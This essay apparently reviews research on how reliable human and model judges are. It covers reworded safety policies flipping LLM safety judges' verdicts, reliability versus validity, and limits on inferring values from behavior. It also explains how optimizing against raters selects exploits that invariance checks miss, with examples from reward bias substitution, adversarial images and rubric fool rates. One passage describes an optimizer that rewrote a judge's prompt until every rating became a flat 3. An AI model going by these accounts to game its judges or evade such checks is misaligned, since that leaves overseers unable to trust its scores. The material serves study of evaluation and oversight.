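Hiring experts may not help. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that even high levels of academic expertise on the issues did not appear to reduce framing or order effects in the kinds of scenario they tested. But framing effects may be smaller than published studies suggest. A meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, led by McDonald (2021), found an average difference of half a standard deviation between groups that read different frames. Correcting for journals' preference for positive results reduced it to 0.22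 standard deviations. At that size, the average person in one group would score higher than about 59 percent of the other group, compared with 50 percent if the frame made no difference.

### Model judges and reworded safety rules

Testers can ask a model judge the same question repeatedly without earlier answers affecting later ones, which makes noise much easier to measure. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) did this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* with judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then label the actions safe or unsafe. They kept the record the same and reworded the policy.

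Weng and colleagues used three kinds of rewrite meant to preserve a policy's meaning. The first restructured sentences, for example by switching between active and passive voice. The second swapped synonyms, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not". The third put exceptions first, so a ban on sharing private information without authorization began by saying that sharing is acceptable with authorization. Three annotators compared each pair of policies on six points: the strength of the obligation, its scope, its exceptions, who has to justify what, the default verdict, and how severe a risk has to be. The researchers used a rewrite only if all three annotators agreed that it preserved all six. On the first attempt, 97 percent passed, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed.

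To measure noise, they ran the same prompt three times and counted how often two runs disagreed. They subtracted this rate, which they call jitter, from the rate at which a rewrite flipped the verdict. The table shows the difference, averaged over the three kinds of rewrite, for two safety policies.

| Model judge | Jitter, first policy | Extra flips, first policy | Extra flips, second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
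| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (readable replies only) | 1.1% | 7.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | not tested |

Without subtracting jitter, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked almost as unstable as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash under the first policy, although most of its flips were noise. Weng and colleagues' headline result is that rewrites flipped up to 9.1 percent of verdicts above jitter. That figure comes from DeepSeek-V3.2 when the rewrite moved exceptions to the front, but their detailed results include a slightly higher one, 10.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash when the rewrite changed sentence structure. The judges did respond to the policy, since switching from a strict to a lenient version changed 32 to 71 percent of the smaller judges' verdicts, almost always from unsafe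 to safe.

In one case, an agent found and republished public-health material, which human labelers judged safe under both strict and lenient standards. DeepSeek-V3.2 also labeled it safe in all three identical runs and again after the sentences were restructured. But when synonyms were swapped or exceptions were moved, it labeled the same actions unsafe and cited copyright.

Weng and colleagues also report that 18 to 43 percent of the four smaller judges' flips happened when an equivalent rewrite was applied to a clear case, meaning one whose strict and lenient human labels agreed. They treat this range as an upper bound because one of the equivalent rewrites, moving an exception, may change which obligation stands out. Without those rewrites, the range falls to between 15.1 and 34.4 percent. Both ranges include flips caused by noise. Three of the five main kinds of rewrite were equivalent,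 and between half and three-quarters of the labeled cases were clear, so roughly 30 to 45 percent of randomly scattered flips would have been of this kind.

For the same reason, it is hard to conclude much from the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model. Weng and colleagues count it as fragile partly because 31 percent of its flips were of this kind, but rewording flipped its verdicts no more often than repeating the same question did. The clear cases alone give better evidence that wording matters, because equivalent rewrites still flipped 2.7 to 6.5 percent of the smaller judges' verdicts above jitter.

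The second policy also changed which judges looked stable. GPT-5.4-mini went from the fewest extra flips among the smaller judges to the most, and Claude Haiku 4.5 ended up with the fewest. A failed check is therefore evidence about a judge using a particular policy, and may be only weak evidence about the same judge under a different policy.

### Following up a failed check

The town with scores of 80 and 45 should first have the rater score the unchanged memo several more times, with the earlier scores hidden. If those scores range from the forties to the eighties, the rewording may not have caused the gap. If they stay near 80, the town should check whether the wording leaks information, perhaps by asking other readers whether either version makes the burst rate sound unusually high.

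The rater could then read both versions side by side. Tversky and Kahneman proposed a test of this kind, in which two descriptions should lead to the same choice if the person would, on reflection, regard them as the same problem. Fisher (2023) objects that seeing both together may change how people interpret each one. Someone who first took "40 percent" to mean at least 40 might take it to mean exactly 40 after seeing "60 percent missed" beside it. If the rater withdraws the 45, that is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that it was a mistake.

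If the gap remains after all this, at least one score depends on something other than soundness, but the town still doesn't know which. The original wording may have inflated its score, or the rewording may have made a good argument hard to follow. Averaging the two scores gives 62.5, which is right only if the errors are equal and opposite. The mains may need replacing whatever the scores are. The gap also doesn't show that anyone found an exploit, since the order of the car stories changed people's judgments without any optimizer involved.

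A developer with thousands of outputs can learn more than the town can. If rewording lowers the scores of outputs selected by an optimizer more than those of outputs picked at random, the optimizer may have been selecting for wording. The developer would first have to have the unchanged outputs scored again, because outputs selected for high scores tend to score lower the second time from noise alone.

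## Why a stable verdict can still be wrong

When the memo about the water mains scores 80, 78, 83 and 81, the town learns that its rater is consistent. People who design psychological tests call this consistency reliability, and they distinguish it from validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. The town wants a valid score, but an invariance check measures only a kind of reliability.

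### Reliability limits validity from above

*Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* (Smits, van der Ark and Conijn, 2017) sets out the standard theory, in which an observed score is the sum of a stable part and a random error. The stable part is the average score over a very large number of repetitions under identical conditions. It is usually called the "true score", which is misleading because the average includes any mistake that recurs every time. If a rater always adds ten points for flattery, the true score includes those ten points.

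For a set of memos, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the stable part:

reliability = variance of the stable part ÷ variance of the observed scores

One way to measure validity is to correlate the scores with a criterion, such as whether later events showed each memo to be sound. The theory assumes that random error doesn't correlate with anything, so only the stable part can contribute to this correlation. It follows that

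validity = √reliability × (correlation of the stable part with the criterion).

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability. Scores with a reliability of 0.49 can have a validity of at most 0.7. This limit supports the claim that invariance checks are necessary, since a rater whose scores are mostly noise can't track soundness closely. But even with a reliability of 1, validity can be zero or negative, because the stable part of the scores may be unrelated to soundness or inversely related to it.

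A measure's validity can fall far below the limit set by its reliability. Smits and colleagues discuss a depression questionnaire with a reliability of 0.93, estimated from how well its questions agree with each other. That puts the upper limit on its validity at 0.96 or higher. Among 242 patients, however, the questionnaire's correlation with a diagnosis from a clinical interview was 0.40. Part of the shortfall is probably because the diagnosis is yes-or-no while the score is graded.

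They also shortened a ten-question version to five questions in two ways. Five questions chosen to agree with each other had an estimated reliability of 0.80 and a validity of 0.33. Five chosen to predict the diagnosis had a lower estimated reliability, 0.63, but a higher validity, 0.40. The square-root rule still holds, because the usual estimate understates reliability when questions cover different things. Questions that agree closely tend to repeat the same information. A developer who keeps only the raters who agree with each other might similarly reduce validity by losing the people who notice different flaws.

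Recurring mistakes can even make a judge look more reliable. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built short science answers from known parts, so that the correct verdict on every line of a checklist was certain, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark them. The model was wrong on 4.7 percent of the lines, almost always because it gave credit for a missing point. Zhu then computed a common measure of how well the lines of a yes-or-no checklist agree, which was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones.

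Errors scattered at random would have lowered the figure to about 0.47. The judge's errors clustered within particular answers and questions, which raised the figure just as real differences between the answers would have. Zhu regards the near-perfect match as partly a coincidence. This measure also differs from an invariance check, since nobody reworded anything. Zhu recommends rewording the judge's instructions to find out whether their wording matters, but says that measuring accuracy requires correct answers for comparison.

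### Eighty approvals

Suppose a civil engineer rates ten engineering reports, five sound and five flawed. A tester makes eight versions of each by combining two wordings, two orders and two days. All ten reports are written the way a civil engineer would write, with jargon and complaints about contractors, and this rater approves anything that seems to come from a colleague. Whoever rewords the reports keeps that style because it seems normal for such a report. The rater therefore approves all 80 versions, so the verdicts are completely consistent even though half of them are wrong.

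The rater's accuracy depends only on the mix of sound and flawed reports. If nine of the ten had been sound, the same rater would have been 90 percent accurate, and people might not have noticed a problem until more flawed reports arrived.

A rater who never rejects anything might make a tester suspicious, but a rater who rejects some reports can fail in the same way. Suppose only four of the ten reports have the engineer's voice, and two of those are sound and two are flawed. The rater approves those four in every version and rejects the other six. The verdicts now differ between reports, and their reliability is 1, the maximum. The rater correctly approves two sound reports and correctly rejects three flawed ones, so accuracy is still 50 percent, and the correlation between approval and soundness is zero.

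A perfectly consistent rater gives a report the same verdict however it is framed. With two possible verdicts, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign verdicts to ten reports, and all of them pass the invariance check. Only one is right about every report, 252 are right about exactly five, and one is wrong about all ten.

By contrast, a careful, unbiased rater who has a 90 percent chance of being right each time, independently of the other times, gives the same verdict on all eight versions of a report only about 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸). A tester who hired the more consistent rater would therefore choose the one who trusts colleagues and is right half the time. This would be a serious mistake, because the majority of the careful rater's eight verdicts would be right more than 99 percent of the time. Taking a majority doesn't help the rater who trusts colleagues, since all eight verdicts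 are the same.

### A judge should also change its mind

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the correct verdict unchanged, and change its verdict when an edit changes the correct one. An invariance check tests only the first condition, and a sensitivity check tests the second. Chen and colleagues define a judge's invariance as the share of harmless edits after which its verdict stays the same, and its sensitivity as the share of consequential edits after which its verdict changes.

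How often a judge keeps its verdict after harmless edits (its invariance) does not logically constrain how often it changes its verdict after consequential ones (its sensitivity). For any s and r between 0 and 1, a judge could keep its verdict with probability s after a harmless edit and change it with probability r after a consequential one, because no edit is both. Such a judge is artificial, since it would have to recognize which kind of edit someone had made. Invariance and sensitivity could therefore still go together in real judges.

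Chen and colleagues also prove that a judge who always gives the same verdict scores a perfect 1 on invariance and 0 on sensitivity. The engineer who approved 80 versions is such a judge. A judge who reverses the verdict after every edit scores 0 on invariance and 1 on sensitivity. Averaging the two scores would give both of these useless judges 0.5, so Chen and colleagues insist on reporting them separately.

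Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee correct verdicts. A judge who approves every flawed report and rejects every sound one meets both, because they keep the verdict after each harmless edit and change it after each consequential one. To rule this out, somebody has to know the correct verdict in at least one case.

Chen and colleagues based their experiment on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some consequential edits widened a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more confident, for example by deleting "may". The harmless edits changed the formatting, formality or clause order. Separate model families wrote the edits, checked them and judged the results.

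Three people decided which edits changed the correct verdict, because if a model had also done this, the experiment would only have compared models with each other. They read each pair of sentences without knowing which was the original, and said which one, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported. The researchers dropped from the analysis any kind of edit on which the three agreed less than 75 percent of the time. Within the remaining kinds, the researchers used only pairs where the majority gave the intended answer, which left 246 consequential edits and 96 harmless ones.

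The study covered four domains and seven model judges. Each judge gave graded scores, and the researchers applied their own cutoff to turn these into verdicts. They compared the judges at cutoffs where each had an invariance of at least 0.90.

| Model judge | Invariance | Sensitivity | Sensitivity to wider claims | Sensitivity to more confident claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
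| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5 percent of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9 percent of consequential ones. They detected a deleted hedge least often, 21 percent of the time. Llama 4 Scout and GLM 4.7 Flash were the most invariant judges and also the least sensitive.

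Invariance was high partly because the researchers chose cutoffs to produce it. The finding is that little sensitivity remained at that level. The true sensitivity could be somewhat lower than 31.9 percent, because verdicts also changed after about 5.5 percent of harmless edits, so a few of the changes after consequential edits were probably noise. It could also be somewhat higher, because a judge may have detected that a claim had become stronger without changing its score enough to cross the cutoff. Most of the seven judges are small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better. Chen and colleagues also predict that pooling several judges, or several answers from one judge, would raise invariance without raising sensitivity, but they have not tested this.

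The definitions and proofs apply to human raters too, because they don't depend on the kind of judge, but the percentages don't apply. The three annotators recognized most of the consequential edits when they saw both versions side by side and knew to look for overclaiming. A rater who reads only one version, with no warning, could easily miss a deleted "may".

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues trained simple programs on the length, punctuation and short letter sequences of answers in MT-Bench, a public set of chatbot answers that people compared in pairs. The best program predicted 67.4 percent of the human votes, against 50 percent for guessing. This is consistent with people voting partly on appearance, although longer or tidier answers may also be better.

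### Adding the change that removes the exploit

A defender of invariance checks can reply that the tester in the engineering example stopped too early. Every exploit fails under some transformation, because removing the exploit is itself a transformation. If someone rewrites the reports as an outsider would have written them, the engineer stops approving them, which exposes the exploit. On this view, invariance is sufficient if the set of transformations is large enough.

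Invariance checks would nearly suffice if they covered every change that preserves soundness, including changes that turn one sound report into a completely different sound report. A rater who passed would have to give all sound reports the same verdict, and all flawed reports the same verdict. Such a rater must be always right, always wrong, approve everything or reject everything. Testing the rater on one report known to be sound and one known to be flawed would show which.

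But nobody could write that list without already knowing which reports are sound. A shorter list requires less knowledge, but still some. Before adding "remove the engineer's voice", the tester has to know that the voice has no bearing on soundness. This is stipulated in the example, but in a real town, people who write like engineers may well know more about pipes, in which case a good rater should be a little less confident in a report without the voice. If the tester includes its removal anyway, a good rater may fail the check. If the tester leaves it out and the voice is irrelevant, the exploit goes undetected.

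The tester also cannot tell from the text alone which edits are harmless, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, that depends on the question the judge is answering. Making a sentence more formal is harmless if the judge is assessing evidence, but not if the judge is assessing tone. The size of an edit doesn't show whether it is harmless either, since changing two words can change a claim and rewriting a whole paragraph can preserve it.

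Their own experiment ran into this problem. They had planned five kinds of harmless edit, but two of them, padding a sentence and adding a description of something already named, fell below the 75 percent agreement they required. In 67 percent of an early batch of 46 pairs, most annotators thought the supposedly harmless edit had changed the claim. The model writing the edits had indeed inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. Filtering out such phrases reduced the figure to 11 percent. But in 32 of 46 pairs, one annotator still thought that a more precise description changed the claim, while the other two almost never did. The researchers dropped both kinds of edit, although these were the ones that could have tested for judges' preference for longer text, one of their best-known biases.

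Defenders of invariance checks can fairly reply that it is often much easier to know that a feature is irrelevant than to know whether a report is sound. A tester doesn't have to dig up a pipe to know that blank lines in a report about it shouldn't matter, and each feature known to be irrelevant makes the check stronger. The check therefore doesn't need an answer key for individual reports, but it is only as good as the tester's general knowledge of which features matter. Testers may lack that knowledge for the influences that are hardest to classify, such as a colleague's voice or a shared local identity.

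### Whether behavior can show which features matter

A tester can't learn which features shouldn't matter just by observing the rater, however long they watch. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone can't separate a person's biases from their values.

They describe a person using a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including every bias and mistake. The result is a policy π, which specifies what the person does in each situation:

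p(R) = π

An observer sees the policy π and wants to infer the reward function R. The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π is enough to prove this. Behavior therefore doesn't rule out any set of values unless the observer already knows something about the planner.

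By the theorem, several explanations fit all of the engineer's verdicts equally well. The engineer may value soundness but be biased toward colleagues, may value backing up colleagues and do it flawlessly, or may even want colleagues' reports to fail but always act against that goal. If the engineer values soundness, the voice is an exploit, and the transformation set should include removing it. But if the engineer values backing up colleagues, the voice is a good reason to approve, and removing it should change the verdict.

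More testing wouldn't settle the matter, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's entire policy, which covers what the person would do and say with every wording, in every order and on every day. If the engineer reads the reports again and says, "I was swayed by the tone, ignore my approval", that is one more piece of behavior, and it reveals a bias only if we assume that people's considered statements reflect their values better than their first verdicts do. The test of whether a rater withdraws a verdict after learning what produced it relies on this assumption. The assumption seems reasonable, although Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with something as trivial as question order.

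The same difficulty affects any attempt to define manipulation by its results. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative ads, sees them buy the products, and concludes that they really like those products. They suggest that such a system overrides a person's values when it puts the person in a situation where their behavior serves those values badly. An exploit does something close to this to a rater. But applying the definition requires first deciding what the person's values are.

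### Does preferring simple explanations help?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One very simple explanation is that the person values nothing and just follows the policy. Another is that the person values only doing whatever the policy prescribes, and always succeeds. Each takes hardly any code beyond that needed to describe the behavior.

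Reversing a sensible explanation also adds almost no complexity. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If p and R fit the person's behavior, then −p and −R fit it too, because the two minus signs cancel. The program for the reversed explanation is at most slightly longer, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer "the engineer wants sound reports and is fairly good at finding them" to "the engineer wants flawed reports and is fairly bad at finding them".

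These results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as flipping a sign take little code. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible explanation to be more complex than the silly ones, which they offer only as a conjecture. Their main reason is that a sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and that people disagree about what counts as rational.

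This conjecture is the weakest part of the case. A sensible explanation can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate something as complicated as human behavior. The argument may also rule out too much, since similar reasoning would suggest that physicists can't separate the laws of nature from the starting conditions of the universe by preferring simple theories. However, an odd division between laws and starting conditions often doesn't matter for predicting events, whereas the tester needs the correct division between values and biases. The basic theorem and the point about reversed values don't depend on the conjecture.

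### What extra assumptions can do

The more practical objection is that nobody has to consider every conceivable planner, because people judge each other's biases all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, about what people tend to value and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. One example is that engineers don't secretly hope to approve faulty pipes.

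Later research has mostly followed this route. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) accepts the impossibility result and assumes that a person has the same biases across many tasks and acts close to optimally. Without some assumption of competence, the data would also fit a person who was trying to do as badly as possible. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that a person gradually learns to act well. This is enough to identify the person's favorite action in each situation, but nothing general about how they rank the rest. The researchers get stronger guarantees by assuming that the person makes mistakes in a particular way, with better options always more likely to be chosen, but they concede that this model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning.

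The experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021) show that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can produce worse estimates of their values than ignoring their behavior altogether. But with the right model of the bias, the person's behavior can reveal more about their values than a perfectly rational person's would.

This matters for training on human feedback because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters' errors are random. If the engineer reliably picks reports in a colleague's voice, a reward model trained on those picks will reward that voice as if it were quality. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), oversight methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue and a person decides between them, also assume that people's choices reflect their true preferences.

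Looking inside the decision-maker could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds an excellent hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confident manner that he will win. Her move is the same in both cases, but the procedure that produces it differs. If Alice were a program, we could read her code, if we knew what its variables stood for. With a human rater, someone would have to work out what the relevant brain activity stands for.

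Finally, the theorem is about values, so it applies most directly to verdicts that depend on them, such as whether a reply about grief was kind enough. The condition of the town's pipes doesn't depend on the engineer's values. The town could dig up some of the mains and see whether reports in an engineer's voice have been right more often than others. If they haven't, the tester would have good reason to include removing that voice in the transformation set, but that reason would come from learning which past reports were right, which rewording them could not have shown.

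## How searching for approval selects exploits that the check cannot see

A rater's blind spot does less damage when nobody is searching for it. The rater who trusts colleagues will approve some flawed reports by accident, but an optimizer that searches for approval will make every report sound like an engineer wrote it.

Choosing from more drafts also makes rare exploits common. Suppose that one draft in a hundred contains a robust exploit, and that such a draft always gets the top score. A developer who picks a draft at random gets an exploit 1 percent of the time. A developer who keeps the best of 64 drafts gets one 47 percent of the time (1 − 0.99⁶⁴), and with 256 drafts this rises to 92 percent. Real exploits won't always get the top score, so the true figures would be lower, but they would still rise with the number of drafts as long as exploits tend to outscore honest work.

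### What the check removes and what it leaves

In an example with invented numbers, raters approve 1,000 memos written by an AI system. Of these, 600 are sound, 300 were approved because of an exploit that depends on particular wording, and 100 were approved because of a robust exploit. The developer then runs an invariance check on all 1,000.

| | Sound | Wording-dependent exploits | Robust exploits | Total |
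|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of passing | 95% | 10% | 95% | |
| After the check | 570 | 30 | 95 | 695 |

The check reduces exploits from 40 percent of all memos to 18 percent of those that pass (125 of 695). But robust exploits make up 76 percent of the exploits that pass, up from a quarter before the check.

Running more rounds of the same check won't help much. Even if further rounds remove every wording-dependent exploit, robust exploits will still make up one in seven of the remaining memos, because they pass as often as sound memos do. For the same reason, a pass is no evidence against a robust exploit, though it is good evidence against a wording-dependent one, since a sound memo is 9.5 times as likely to pass.

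So far the system has not adapted to the check. Now suppose the developer trains it on the results, rewarding only the memos that pass. Wording-dependent exploits are no longer rewarded, so training makes them rarer. If robust exploits take their place, the next 1,000 memos might look like this.

| | Sound | Wording-dependent exploits | Robust exploits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 600 | 50 | 350 | 1,000 |
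| After the check | 570 | 5 | 332.5 | 907.5 |

The system still produces 400 exploits per thousand memos, but the check now removes few of them. Exploits make up 37 percent of the memos that pass, twice the earlier share. The pass rate has risen from about 70 percent to 91 percent, which could be mistaken for progress.

The developer can't detect this from the pass rate. Suppose the 250 missing wording-dependent exploits had all become sound memos, giving 850 sound memos, 50 wording-dependent exploits and 100 robust ones. The pass rate would again be 91 percent, because sound memos and robust exploits pass equally often, but exploits would make up only 11 percent of what passed.

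Selection for exploits that the check cannot see can happen even if the developer never uses the check in training. A developer who trains ten versions of a system and releases the one with the highest pass rate also selects against wording-dependent exploits, without controlling what replaces them.

### Optimizing over many changes at once

Researchers who study adversarial images went through a similar episode. Early adversarial images often stopped working after a small rotation or shift, which suggested that real cameras, which never see an object from quite the same angle twice, might be fairly safe. Athalye and colleagues, who made the turtle that a classifier took for a rifle, removed this protection by including the changes in the search. Their method looks for an altered image x′ that maximizes

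E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))],

where P(y | t(x′)) is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label y after transformation t, and d measures how different the altered image looks from the original x. E is the average over transformations drawn at random from a chosen set T, and λ sets the cost of a visible difference. The logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, so the search gains most by repairing the views in which the pattern fails worst.

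The method worked on nearly everything they tried. They altered 1,000 photographs and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifting, noise and lighting. On average, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label 96.4 percent of the time. For 200 simulated three-dimensional objects the average was 83.4 percent, although the rate was much lower for a few. A printed baseball designed to be classified as an espresso fooled the classifier less often than the turtle did. The classifier called it an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs and a baseball in 10.

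Athalye and colleagues warn that their method guarantees nothing for transformations outside the chosen set T. In practice, a crude simulation of printing, lighting and camera noise was enough to produce objects that fooled the classifier in real rooms. They concluded that randomly transforming the input isn't a secure defense, because an attacker can optimize against the same transformations.

Later research mostly supports this. *DRIFT* (2025) tested two older defenses that transform an image before classifying it, and let the attacker optimize through the transformations. Accuracy fell below 10 percent on two of the classifiers. The paper's own defense kept it above 50 percent on the same two, and above 60 percent on another. So an attacker who knows the defense doesn't always succeed, though many defenses of this type looked strong until someone attacked them this way.

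A developer could set up the same kind of search against raters in good faith. To reduce the influence of wording, the developer might reasonably average a memo's score over several rewordings and use the average as a reward. This also rewards whatever wins approval in all of them. Athalye and colleagues aimed for a wrong label when they made the turtle, whereas the developer aims for approval, which a sound memo can also win.

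### Penalizing one bias can feed another

The invented example assumes that pressure moves from exploits that a check catches to exploits that it misses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports a shift of this kind in real training runs that penalized length. Developers often penalize length because reward models often favor long answers. The researchers trained a small language model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word). They did four runs each with no penalty, a moderate penalty and a strong penalty.

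As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less informative. The chance that a right answer carried more confidence than a wrong one fell from 72 to 65 percent. Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions dropped from 56 to 41 percent, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused both changes.

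Lamparth and colleagues explain that hedging takes up words and that reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher. A model under pressure to be brief can therefore drop its hedges to both shorten its answer and raise its score. Some of the lost accuracy might have a simpler cause, since a model with less room may leave out reasoning that would have led it to the right answer. Sycophancy, which they also tracked, didn't change significantly.

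They then proved that nobody can rule out such a shift by testing on a fixed collection of answers. In the standard theory of this kind of training, the trained model's chance of giving answer y to prompt x is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model, R is the reward, and β sets how strongly training holds the model close to its starting point. A fixed collection shows how R scores the answers in that collection. It doesn't show which answers training will make common, because that also depends on π₀.

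The proof constructs four cases that differ only in the starting model. Every score that anyone could compute from the fixed collection is the same in all four, even for someone who knows the true quality of every answer in it. After training, however, the four models differ:

- One gives better answers, and no other bias has moved.
- Another gives better answers, but a different bias has moved.
- In the third, a different bias has moved and the answers are no better.
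- The last gives worse answers, because the correction removed something useful.

The result shows that this can happen in a simplified mathematical setting, but not how often it happens in practice. An invariance check on stored outputs seems to have the same weakness, since the rewordings only add more fixed data. A penalty for scores that vary with wording would also correct one bias among many, which is the kind of step the theorem is about.

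A second theorem describes a sufficient test, which compares the answers of models trained with and without the correction and measures both their true quality and every other bias of concern. The test can certify only that none of the listed biases changed. It also requires knowing the answers' true quality, which developers hire raters to judge when they have no answer key.

Lamparth and colleagues looked for this evidence in 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported all of it. In five of the works, including two that they re-tested, true quality fell in at least one setting. One of the re-tested corrections cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on a standard set of prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now gave higher rewards to shorter ones, and in three of them this new bias was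 stronger than the original.

### Stable judges that are easy to fool

An optimizer can produce a perfectly stable judge by accident. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prototype in which a model judge rated software projects from 1 to 5, and a second model kept rewriting the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the surrounding software silently filled in a 3 for everything. Because a flat 3 was closer to the reference average than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the change.

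A judge that gives everything a 3 would pass any invariance check. The flaw in this case was in the software rather than in anyone's judgment, so the incident is weak evidence about persuasion. But the optimizer exploited the flaw without anyone directing it to, because it kept whatever lowered the measured error.

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (*PReMISE*, 2026) tested more directly whether stable judges are harder to exploit. They compared five existing methods of producing rubrics, the written lists of criteria that a model judge applies to a response, with their own method, PReMISE, on four collections of human preferences. To measure paraphrase stability, they reworded each rubric without changing its meaning and correlated the judge's scores before and after. They also measured how well three model judges agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

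In the exploitability test, one model wrote responses meant to score high on a criterion while violating its purpose, and the judge scored them. A verifier model, which was shown neither the score nor the strategy, then decided which high-scoring responses were exploits. The fool rate is the share of the 500 attempts per criterion that scored at least 7 out of 10 and that the verifier labeled as exploits.

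| Method that produced the rubric | Paraphrase stability | Agreement between judges | Fool rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 0.544 | 0.558 | 51.7% |
| AutoRule | 0.585 | 0.513 | 50.2% |
| PReMISE | 0.597 | 0.531 | 46.4% |
| CritiQ | 0.592 | 0.358 | 43.9% |
| AgentEval | 0.702 | 0.582 | 33.0% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.365 | 0.319 | 29.7% |

The most stable rubrics (AgentEval) and the least stable ones (Auto-Rubric) had the two lowest fool rates. Inverse CAI had the second-highest agreement and the highest fool rate. Across the six methods, the correlation between stability and fool rate is about +0.27, whereas it would be negative if stability protected a judge. Six methods are too few to establish a trend in either direction, and Auto-Rubric is unusual because its criteria applied to only about 3 percent of the prompts on which Roy and colleagues measured this.

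Their repairs give cleaner evidence because they changed one set of rubrics and nothing else in the test. They rewrote the PReMISE criteria to close loopholes, for example by capping the score or listing things not to reward. The fool rate dropped from 46.4 to 36.0 percent, while agreement barely moved (from 0.531 to 0.519), as did paraphrase stability (from 0.597 to 0.609). A developer who monitored only agreement and stability would hardly have noticed that exploitability had fallen by more than a fifth.

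The experiment has limits. Roy and colleagues reworded the rubrics, not the responses, so their set of transformations differs from the one in the memo example. The judges, the attacker and the verifier were all language models. A majority vote of three people confirmed only 72.7 percent of the exploits the verifier flagged, so the true fool rates may be lower. They may also be higher, since a better attacker could find exploits that this one missed.

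### Searching against people

Searching directly for what sways people is slow, because an optimizer needs a great many responses and people take time to give them. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) got around this by training a neural network to imitate people's choices and then training an adversary against the imitation. They then tested the adversary on new people. RLHF has a similar structure, with the reward model as the imitation.

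In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, hoping for a smiley face worth one cent. Before each choice, an adversary set which squares would pay. It had to make each square pay exactly 25 times, so neither was better overall. Even so, 157 people chose the adversary's target square 70 percent of the time. In simulations, the adversary mostly made the other square pay when the person was unlikely to choose it.

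In another task, people had to press a key for common symbols but not for rare ones. The adversary could only change the order of the symbols and could not see how people were responding. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The third task was a ten-round investment game. An adversary trained to make as much money as possible repaid investors generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply. Another adversary, trained to equalize earnings, used the same kind of influence to produce a fairer split.

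The adversary did better when the imitation was better. An adversary trained on human data steered the simulated people to its preferred square 76 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for one trained on a textbook learning algorithm. With real people, the first adversary's success rate fell to 70 percent. An inaccurate reward model would presumably limit exploits of human judgment in the same way, because some of what fools the model won't fool a person.

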